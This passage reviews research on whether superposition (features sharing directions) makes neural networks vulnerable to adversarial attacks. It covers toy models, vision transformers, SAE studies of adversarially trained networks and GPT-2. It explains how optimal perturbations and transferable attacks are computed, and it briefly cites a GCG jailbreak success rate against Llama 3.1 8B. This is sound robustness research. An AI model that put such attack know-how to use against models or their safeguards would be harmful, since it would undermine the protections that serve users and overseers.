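Stevinson and colleagues varied superposition by changing the number of hidden dimensions, without making the data sparser. In their argmax task, each number in the input is evidence for one of k classes, and the correct class is the one with the most total evidence. One linear layer compresses the input x into m dimensions, h = W_e x, and a second computes the score w_c · h for each class c. The networks were trained with cross-entropy loss and reached over 95% accuracy.

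The advantage of this task is that the experimenter can recompute the correct answer after any change to the input, whereas with photographs, researchers have to assume that a small change doesn't alter the true class. In this task, an attack counted as successful only if it changed the network's answer without changing the correct one.

The best attack follows from a short calculation. Suppose the attacker wants the network to choose class t instead of the correct class s. The lead of t over s is (w_t − w_s) · h. A perturbation δ changes h by W_e δ, so it changes the lead by

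(w_t − w_s) · W_e δ = (W_eᵀ(w_t − w_s)) · δ.

For a fixed ℓ2 length, a dot product is largest when the two vectors point the same way, so the best δ is proportional to W_eᵀ(w_t − w_s). The change to each input i is proportional to v_i · (w_t − w_s), where v_i is that input's direction in the compressed layer. If all the classes have perpendicular directions, this change is zero for every class except s and t. If the directions overlap, the attacker also gains from changing the evidence for other classes.

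The pentagon shows how much this can matter. Suppose five classes share two dimensions, each class has one input, and the network reads each class along the direction in which its evidence arrives. The table shows the best attack of ℓ2 length 0.04 that aims to turn an A into a B.

| Class | Direction | Evidence before | Evidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0° | 0.600 | 0.585 |
| B (target) | 72° | 0.500 | 0.515 |
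| C | 144° | 0.300 | 0.324 |
| D | 216° | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| E | 288° | 0.300 | 0.276 |

A still has the most evidence, by 0.07. But its score falls from 0.362 to 0.325, while B's rises from 0.293 to 0.330, so the network now outputs B. The largest changes are to C and E. If the five directions were perpendicular, each score would equal the evidence for that class, and the network would output B only if B had more evidence than A.

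### Testing the prediction

Stevinson and colleagues trained five networks of each size, attacked them with ℓ2 PGD, and compared the resulting perturbations with the predicted ones.

| Classes | Dimensions | Cosine similarity with prediction | With a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| 90 | 30 | 0.92 | 0.00 |

A similarity near one mostly confirms that PGD works properly on a linear network. PGD follows gradients, and because these networks are linear, the gradient of one class's lead over another points in the best attack direction everywhere.

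Removing the superposition gives better evidence that it caused the vulnerability. When the networks had one dimension per class, they learned perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 PGD attacks succeeded at any perturbation limit tested. In another experiment, Stevinson and colleagues forced one class to stay perpendicular to all the others during training. Attacks between the remaining classes then did not change that class's inputs.

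They also held the number of dimensions fixed and added classes. Robust accuracy fell steadily as the number of classes per dimension rose, which they took as evidence that superposition matters separately from a network's capacity. But this experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of superposition. With more classes, the top two are likely to have closer totals, so a smaller error in reading them is enough to change the answer.

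### Why some attacks transfer

Superposition could explain why an attack made for one network often works on another. If the second network's directions are a rotated copy of the first's, the best attack is the same for both. Rotating both W_e and the class vectors by a matrix Q gives (QW_e)ᵀQ(w_t − w_s), which equals W_eᵀ(w_t − w_s) because QᵀQ is the identity.

Stevinson and colleagues tested this by changing which inputs tended to be active together. They trained networks with seven classes and two dimensions from different random starts, then tried each network's adversarial examples on others.

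| Training data | Arrangement across networks | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs independent | Varies freely | 5% |
| Inputs active in pairs | Pairs perpendicular, the rest free | 33% |
| Neighbouring classes often active together | Nearly identical | 98% |

This result is stronger evidence than the cosine similarities, because PGD does not guarantee that an attack computed on one network will work on another. Transfer attacks are a weak test of a defence, as they were for k-WTA, and the result suggests one reason is that a defence that changes a layer may also change how its features are arranged.

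### Vision transformers with a bottleneck

Stevinson and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in their vision transformers, where the narrow layer made the ten classes of CIFAR-10 share between two and ten dimensions.

For each successful attack, they compared the predicted and actual effects on the score of every class except the source class s and the target class t, which would match automatically. The predicted effect on class c is w_c · (w_t − w_s), which depends only on the weights of the output layer. They estimated the actual effect by multiplying the pixel changes by the gradient of each class's score. For example, an attack that changed the classification from truck to car also lowered the score for horse and raised the score for ship, as predicted.

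| Dimensions for CIFAR-10's ten classes | Average overlap between classes | Accuracy, unaltered images | Correlation, predicted and actual effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 58.7% | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 79.0% | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 87.4% | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 89.3% | 0.16 |

The correlation also fell as the layer widened on three other datasets, including CIFAR-100, where it dropped from 0.61 to 0.34. Networks trained from different random starts developed similar overlaps, and similar classes, such as cat and dog, were closer together. The overlap followed the same trend in ResNet-50 networks whose accuracy varied less, so the change doesn't seem to be a side effect of lower accuracy.

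Some of the correlation follows from the architecture. The image affects the class scores only through the narrow layer, so an attack's effect on all ten classes depends on how it moves that layer's activation vector. When the layer has two dimensions, the vector can move in few distinct ways, and a successful attack has to move it in a direction that favours the target class over the source class. If the class directions were spread evenly around a circle, random directions that met this condition would give an average correlation of about 0.6, which is clearly lower than the measured 0.89.

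### What the correlation leaves out

This correlation describes the form of successful attacks, not how often attacks succeed. Two networks could have the same robust accuracy even if attacks on one disturb many classes and attacks on the other disturb only two.

The robust accuracy of these transformers barely rose as the layer widened, which gives little support to the idea that less overlap makes a network robust. The widest network was much better than the narrowest at classifying unaltered images, so it lost a larger share of its correct answers under PGD at 2/255. About 15% of them stayed correct, compared with about 20% for the narrowest network.

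That doesn't show that overlap is harmless. A network that can't separate the classes well may respond less strongly to any change in the image, which could offset the harm from overlap. The wider layer changes only the last step, so features may still overlap in the eleven or so layers before it. But an intervention that eliminated adversarial examples in the toy networks made little difference to robust accuracy here.

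Overlap between classes can also arise without a narrow layer. Stevinson and colleagues trained transformers with 384 dimensions before the output and increased the weight decay, a penalty on large weights. They estimated how many dimensions each network effectively used by counting the principal components needed to explain 95% of the variation. As weight decay rose from 0.1 to 2.0, this number fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between predicted and actual attack effects rose from 0.14 to 0.79. The largest increase in correlation, from 0.40 to 0.68, came as the number of components fell from 10 to 9.

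Stevinson and colleagues suggest that ordinary regularisation may therefore create vulnerabilities by accident. These measurements show that attacks take the predicted form, but again they don't show that attacks succeed more often. The result does fit with Barsbey and colleagues' finding that networks with a few dominant directions were less robust. Stevinson and colleagues add that the number of dimensions alone doesn't determine which attacks work, because the classes can be arranged in many ways within the same number of dimensions.

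They claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not that it is necessary. An attack exploits whichever weakness requires the smallest change to the input, and in a network with plenty of dimensions, that weakness may not be superposition. Their results are consistent with this. When the transformers had ten dimensions for ten classes, overlap between the classes predicted little about the attacks, yet most attacks still succeeded with changes held to a quarter of the usual size limit.

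### No direct test in full-sized networks

Nobody appears to have removed superposition from a full-sized network and measured whether the network became more robust. In 2025, Gorton and Lewis wrote that they had no way to control superposition in real models, and no study from 2026 seems to report one. The closest experiment is widening the final layer of a vision transformer, but this controls only the overlap between classes.

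A direct test is difficult for two reasons. First, the features in a real network have to be found, not chosen by the experimenter as in a toy model, and an SAE only approximates them. SAEs may still be usable for this purpose, because Stevinson and colleagues found that attacks on CLIP mostly still work when an SAE replaces a layer's activations. Second, any change that reduces overlap between features, such as making a layer wider or learning fewer features, also changes what the network can do.

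Researchers have also tested the reverse effect by making networks robust and then estimating how much superposition remains. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) did this for several architectures and found that adversarial training reduces the number of features in some networks but increases it in others.

### Do individual neurons mix concepts?

In late 2026, several researchers questioned whether neural networks mix unrelated concepts as much as the superposition account suggests. They studied neurons in a transformer's MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process each token separately after attention has moved information between tokens.

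In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that the interpretability company Goodfire published in October 2026, Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata estimated that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of these halves have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. The figures depend on what counts as a single job, and Cammarata calls the overall argument a working hypothesis.

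The essay also revisits InceptionV1, the image network that supplied some of the best-known early evidence for superposition. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata found that later improvements in architecture made 99% to 100% of them easy to interpret, with no change in the network's size or training data. Smaller versions of the improved network learned broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, instead of combining unrelated things to save space.

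*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many alternative MLP blocks. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in these blocks raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single dominant function, although some mixed unrelated ones. Lewis, who also worked on the paper, had argued a year earlier that superposition is a cause of adversarial examples.

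*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what neurons add to a model's output. In Llama 3.1 8B, one neuron promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs are unrelated, but the neuron's contribution is the same. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

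*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) disputes that networks are this tidy. It measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token if their loss may rise by 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Fully explaining one prediction would therefore still involve many thousands of neurons. The post doesn't test Cammarata's 90% estimate.

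### Clean neurons can have overlapping directions

These findings about neurons don't carry over directly to the interference calculation, which concerns directions. Each MLP neuron adds its output to the residual stream along a particular direction. If there are more neurons than the stream has dimensions, those directions can't all be perpendicular, even if each neuron represents only one feature.

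Llama 3 8B, for example, has a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, from which it computes scores for more than 128,000 output tokens, or about 31 per dimension. The directions used to score these tokens can't all be perpendicular, even if each MLP neuron represents only one feature. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons.

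Conversely, *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* (Chan, 2024) describes ways a neuron can respond to several unrelated things without superposition. For example, if features have perpendicular directions that don't line up with the neurons, every neuron will seem to mix several features even though the features don't interfere with each other. Rotating the layer's axes would then make the neurons easier to interpret without changing how far an ℓ2 attacker can move any feature's reading.

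The 2026 findings therefore neither confirm nor refute the claim that overlapping directions make networks vulnerable. They do weaken one argument for it, since researchers often took neurons with mixed meanings as evidence that superposition is widespread. They also suggest that a model whose neurons rarely mix concepts can still be easy to attack. Llama 3.1 8B, the source of the "John" example, gave harmful replies to about half of the requests in Saiyed and colleagues' GCG jailbreak tests, although those jailbreaks may not exploit interference at all.

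There is also some doubt about the calculation's underlying assumption that a network represents each feature as a direction and adds features together. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) found a single vector that steered a language model toward four different tasks, depending on the strength applied. Two other vectors each steered the model toward a different task, but their sum steered it toward an unrelated one. In the argmax networks, doubling a perturbation doubles its effect, and the effects of two perturbations add up. If language models respond to combined changes as irregularly as in Hewitt's experiments, the overlaps between directions may not predict which attacks will succeed.

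## Experiments that train for robustness and then inspect the features

Adversarial training makes a network resist attacks without pushing it to be sparse. Researchers can therefore reverse the earlier experiments by making a network robust, then checking whether its features have become fewer, less overlapping or easier to interpret.

Finding less overlap between features in a robust network would not show that sparsity produces robustness. Adversarial training also makes a network less sensitive to small changes in its input and changes which patterns it relies on, so the reduced overlap could be a side effect that does nothing to stop an attack. A negative result would be more informative. If overlap were the main cause of adversarial examples, robust networks should have less of it, so finding as much overlap in a robust network as in a normally trained one would count against the theory.

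### Toy models after adversarial training

Gorton and Lewis trained a second set of their 100-feature toy models on an even mix of ordinary and attacked inputs. On the same data, these adversarially trained models stored fewer features per dimension than the ordinary ones and were less vulnerable to attack. In one pair, the robust model's features overlapped about half as much on average as the ordinary model's. Attacks on the ordinary model activated many interfering features at once, while attacks on the robust model activated few.

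The adversarially trained models were often more robust than their amount of superposition would predict, so the number of features per dimension doesn't fully explain the improvement. This fits Gorton and Lewis's suggestion that some arrangements of features are less vulnerable to attack than others, but robust and ordinary models trained on the same data had very similar arrangements.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* examines which features adversarially trained models drop. In its main experiment, 30 of the 100 features were strong (multiplied by 6) and 70 were weak (multiplied by 0.2). The weak features represented what Ilyas and colleagues call non-robust features, which help a network predict correctly but are easy for an attacker to disrupt. At all four levels of feature sparsity tested, the adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 weak features. The ordinary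 model kept all 100 at the two highest levels.

The design nearly guarantees this result. The attack limit is a tenth of the average input's length, and the strong features supply almost all of that length. By a rough calculation, the limit is at least five times the strength of a weak feature, so an attacker can erase or fake any weak feature. Ignoring a weak feature also adds a squared error of at most 0.04, compared with 36 for a strong one. In a real classifier, however, dropping a feature that is faint in the pixels may reduce accuracy a lot.

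### Sparse autoencoders on robust image networks

To test real networks, Gorton and Lewis used ResNet-18s that another group had trained on ImageNet, one with ordinary training and the others with adversarial training at ℓ2 limits of 1, 3 and 5. They trained SAEs on the outputs of the networks' four main stages, keeping the 8, 16 or 32 strongest features. At each of these settings, the SAEs reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately.

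Gorton and Lewis interpret lower SAE error as a sign of less superposition. A network with more superposition has more features in total and more of them active at once, so an SAE that can keep only a few must leave more out. The features are also packed more tightly, which makes it harder for the SAE to separate neighbouring ones. Gorton and Lewis say they can't think of any other change that would lower the error.

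Adversarial training may concentrate activity in fewer directions. Suppose a layer has 100 perpendicular features, all equally strong. An SAE that perfectly reconstructs only eight of them misses 92% of the squared length of the activations. If those eight were three times as strong as the others, it would miss only 56%. The error would fall by more than a third even though the features don't overlap in either case.

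Such concentration can even accompany more overlap. In Stevinson and colleagues' vision transformers, heavier weight decay confined activity to fewer dimensions, and attacks then followed the overlaps between classes more closely. Such activations might be easier for an SAE to reconstruct.

A good SAE score also doesn't prove that the SAE has found the network's real features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), reports that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations.

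Gorton and Lewis also counted how many SAE features were active on ordinary and attacked images.

| Part of the network | Ordinary images | FGSM (one step) | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36 | 46 | 40 |
| Stage 1 | 33 | 42 | 42 |
| Stage 2 | 62 | 68 | 76 |
| Stage 3 | 73 | 75 | 101 |
| Stage 4 | 126 | 128 | 351 |

In the last stage, PGD nearly tripled the number of active features. We would expect this if attacks work by nudging many overlapping features. But an SAE trained on ordinary images may need extra features to describe any unusual activation. Comparing PGD with random noise that moves the activations equally far would help separate these explanations.

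### Counting effective features

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* uses a different measure, which counts features by how much the network uses them. It first trains an SAE on a layer and adds up each SAE feature's activation over many inputs. Dividing by the total for all features gives that feature's share, p_i. The number of effective features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

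F = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i).

If four features each have a share of 0.25, F is 4. If one has a share of 0.7 and the other three have 0.1 each, the entropy is 0.94 and F is about 2.6, because the three smaller features contribute less. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the paper's measure of superposition. With two neurons, this measure is 2 in the first example and about 1.3 in the second.

In toy models with a known amount of superposition, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the reference values. In real networks, its value depends on the SAE's settings, so the paper recommends using it only to compare networks measured in the same way.

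The measure also does not account for the directions of the features. If F exceeds the number of neurons and the SAE has found the right features, some of them must overlap. But F can double without any two features overlapping, as long as it does not exceed the number of neurons.

### When adversarial training adds features

If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce it everywhere. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* tested this on small fully connected and convolutional networks, using handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothes (Fashion-MNIST), and on ResNet-18 using CIFAR-10. The effect went in both directions:

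- With two classes to tell apart, adversarial training raised the number of effective features to as much as twice the original. With ten classes, it lowered the number by up to 60%, most of all in early layers.
- With three classes, mild adversarial training added features and stronger training removed them.
- Pictures of clothes, which are harder to classify than digits, shifted the effect toward fewer features.
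- Networks with a single hidden layer of eight units lost features on every task. Those with 512 units gained features, even with ten classes.
- In ResNet-18, early layers lost up to half their effective features, middle layers stayed about the same, and late layers gained up to four times as many. In a network a quarter as wide, the gain in late layers disappeared.

The paper's explanation is that a network with spare capacity adds features that help it resist attacks, while one without it keeps only the necessary ones. This fits the broad pattern but not every result. For example, some fully connected networks had fewer features with two classes than with three.

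The paper varies the strength of adversarial training but doesn't report robust accuracy alongside the feature counts. The omission matters most for the smallest networks, because adversarial training can fail in them altogether, as it did in the smallest MNIST network that Ye and colleagues trained from scratch. A network that failed like this would probably have few features, but not because it had become robust.

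The overall figures for ResNet-18 also mostly describe its late layers, because they weight each layer by its number of parameters and the last two stages contain more than 90% of the parameters. By this measure, wider networks gained far more features than narrow ones.

### Why the two ResNet-18 results differ

The two studies used the same architecture but little else was the same.

| | Gorton and Lewis | *Superposition as Lossy Compression* |
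|---|---|---|
| Images | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | CIFAR-10, 10 classes |
| Adversarial training | ℓ2 limits of 1, 3 and 5 | PGD, 10 steps of 2/255 |
| SAE size | 8 times the layer's width | 4 times the layer's width |
| How the SAE is kept sparse | Keeps the 8, 16 or 32 strongest features | Penalty on total activation |
| Measure | Reconstruction error | Effective features |
| Result with adversarial training | Lower error | Fewer features in early layers, more in late ones |

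The number of classes could explain the conflict if the reconstruction errors do reflect superposition. ResNet-18's last stage has 512 channels, which is plenty for ten classes but not for 1,000. On the capacity explanation, adversarial training should then add features on CIFAR-10 and remove them on ImageNet. (Gorton and Lewis give the widths of the four stages as 256 to 2,048, which are those of ResNet-50, so there is some doubt about exactly what they measured.)

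The measures could also lead to different conclusions about the same network, because reconstruction error depends on how many features each image needs, while F depends on how many the network uses across all images. Suppose every image activates eight features. F is 16 if the network draws them equally from a pool of 16, and 400 if it draws them equally from a pool of 400. An SAE that keeps eight features per image could reconstruct the activations perfectly in both cases. Adversarial training could therefore reduce the number of features per image while increasing the total.

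The sparsity penalty is another complication because its effect depends on the size of the activations. If they all doubled, the squared reconstruction error would grow fourfold but the penalty only twofold, so the SAE would keep more weak features. Gorton and Lewis standardised each network's activations to limit such effects, but the settings listed in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* don't include this step. If adversarial training enlarged the activations in late layers, the increase in size could produce some of the extra features there.

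*Superposition as Lossy Compression* also combines counts from ordinary and attacked images in its trends. Attacks alone nearly tripled the number of active features in the last stage of Gorton and Lewis's network, so attacked images may inflate the counts for late layers. Applying both measures to the same networks, on ordinary images only, would show how much of the conflict comes from the methods.

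### Simpler activations and circuit size in GPT-2

Adversarial training may simplify a layer's activations without shrinking the circuits that perform particular tasks. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, tested this by training seven copies of GPT-2 Small further on the same billion tokens of web text. One copy was trained normally, and the other six were also trained against attacks on the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens when they enter the model. Each attack used ten gradient steps to move each embedding by up to 5%, 7.5% or 10% of the average embedding's length.

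This is a different kind of robustness from resistance to jailbreaks, where an attacker has to swap whole tokens and can't nudge their embeddings.

The main task was to complete sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to" with the right name. All seven models were more than 99% accurate. To find each model's circuit, Elimadi ranked its 32,491 internal connections by estimated importance, kept only the highest-ranked ones working normally, and gave the rest the values they would have had with the two names swapped. A circuit's faithfulness is the share of the model's normal preference for the right name that the circuit recovers, on a scale where the model scores zero when all its connections have the swapped values.

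In the table, the weight is the share of the training loss that came from attacked text. "Active features" is the number of SAE features active at the relevant words, and the last three columns give the number of connections needed to reach each level of faithfulness.

| Attack limit, weight | Rise in loss under attack | SAE error | Active features | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
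| Ordinary training | 1.642 | 1.153 | 1,601 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| 5%, 0.2 | 0.655 | 1.132 | 1,483 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 7.5%, 0.2 | 0.556 | 1.128 | 1,408 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 10%, 0.2 | 0.495 | 1.124 | 1,371 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 5%, 0.5 | 0.494 | 1.143 | 1,370 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 7.5%, 0.5 | 0.413 | 1.130 | 1,266 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 10%, 0.5 | 0.362 | 1.126 | 1,182 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

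The number of active features fell steadily as robustness increased, and the most robust model had 26% fewer than the ordinary one. SAE error was lower in all the robust models than in the ordinary one, but at each attack limit, raising the weight from 0.2 to 0.5 made the model more robust and slightly raised the error. This is another reason not to treat SAE error as a direct measure of how robustness affects features.

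Elimadi also measured the activations without an SAE and found that their variation became more concentrated in a few directions as robustness increased. Such a change could lower SAE error without reducing overlap, but it can't explain why the error rose with the higher weight.

Simpler activations didn't consistently mean a smaller circuit, and the results depended on how faithful the circuit had to be. At 70% faithfulness, which Elimadi considers too low to count as a circuit, the most robust model needed 1,000 connections and the ordinary model needed 512. At 85%, the ordinary model and five of the six robust ones needed 1,000. At 95%, every robust model needed 2,000, compared with 16,000 for the ordinary model.

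The eightfold difference at 95% faithfulness depends on how the threshold is applied. The most robust model's circuit reached 97% with 2,000 connections, but fell to 92% with 4,000 and rose to 98% with 8,000. If a circuit had to stay above 95% as connections were added, the comparison would be 8,000 against 16,000, a twofold difference. The measurements also come from one set of 200 prompts, with one run per model. The direction of the difference is more reliable, since it appeared in all six robust models and in another pair of models trained on different web text.

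Adversarial training also made the model worse at a second task, in which it has to choose a year later than one in the prompt. The score fell from 0.671 in the ordinary model to 0.442 in the most robust one. The robust model used fewer features on this task too, but that may only be because it had become worse at the task.

### Features that people can recognise

Robust networks can be easier to interpret for reasons other than having fewer features. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, compared ordinary and adversarially trained ResNet-50s. They took one photograph and changed its pixels until the network's last hidden layer responded much as it did to a second, unrelated photograph. The result looked like the second photograph when they used the adversarially trained network, but often still looked like the first when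 they used the ordinary one.

Changing images to make a single unit respond as strongly as possible produced recognisable patterns in robust networks, and a given unit produced the same kind of pattern from different starting images. In ordinary networks, the results tended to look meaningless.

Part of this follows from robustness itself. If small changes to an image can't move the hidden layer's response far, then matching the response to a very different photograph requires a large, visible change. Robustness doesn't guarantee that the change will make sense to a person, so that part of the result is notable. The evidence is mostly example images, and it doesn't show whether the robust networks had fewer features or less overlap between them.

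As another explanation, *Superposition as Lossy Compression* suggests that adversarial training may replace uninterpretable shortcuts with richer, interpretable features. A network could then become easier to interpret while gaining features.

### What this evidence supports

Adversarial training changes how networks organise their features, but the direction varies with the task, the network's capacity, the layer and the measure used. Some networks gained features, which is evidence against the idea that robustness always requires fewer of them. It is weaker evidence against the idea that overlap between features causes vulnerability, because a wide layer can hold more features without more overlap.

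These experiments also don't show whether reduced overlap causes the robustness. Adversarial training might make a network robust by reducing overlap, or the network might drop fragile features for other reasons, which would also reduce overlap. To tell these apart, researchers have to reduce overlap without adversarial training and then attack the network. When Stevinson and colleagues did this in toy networks, the attacks stopped working. In vision transformers, robust accuracy barely rose, but they controlled only the overlap between classes in the final layer, so features in earlier layers may still have overlapped.
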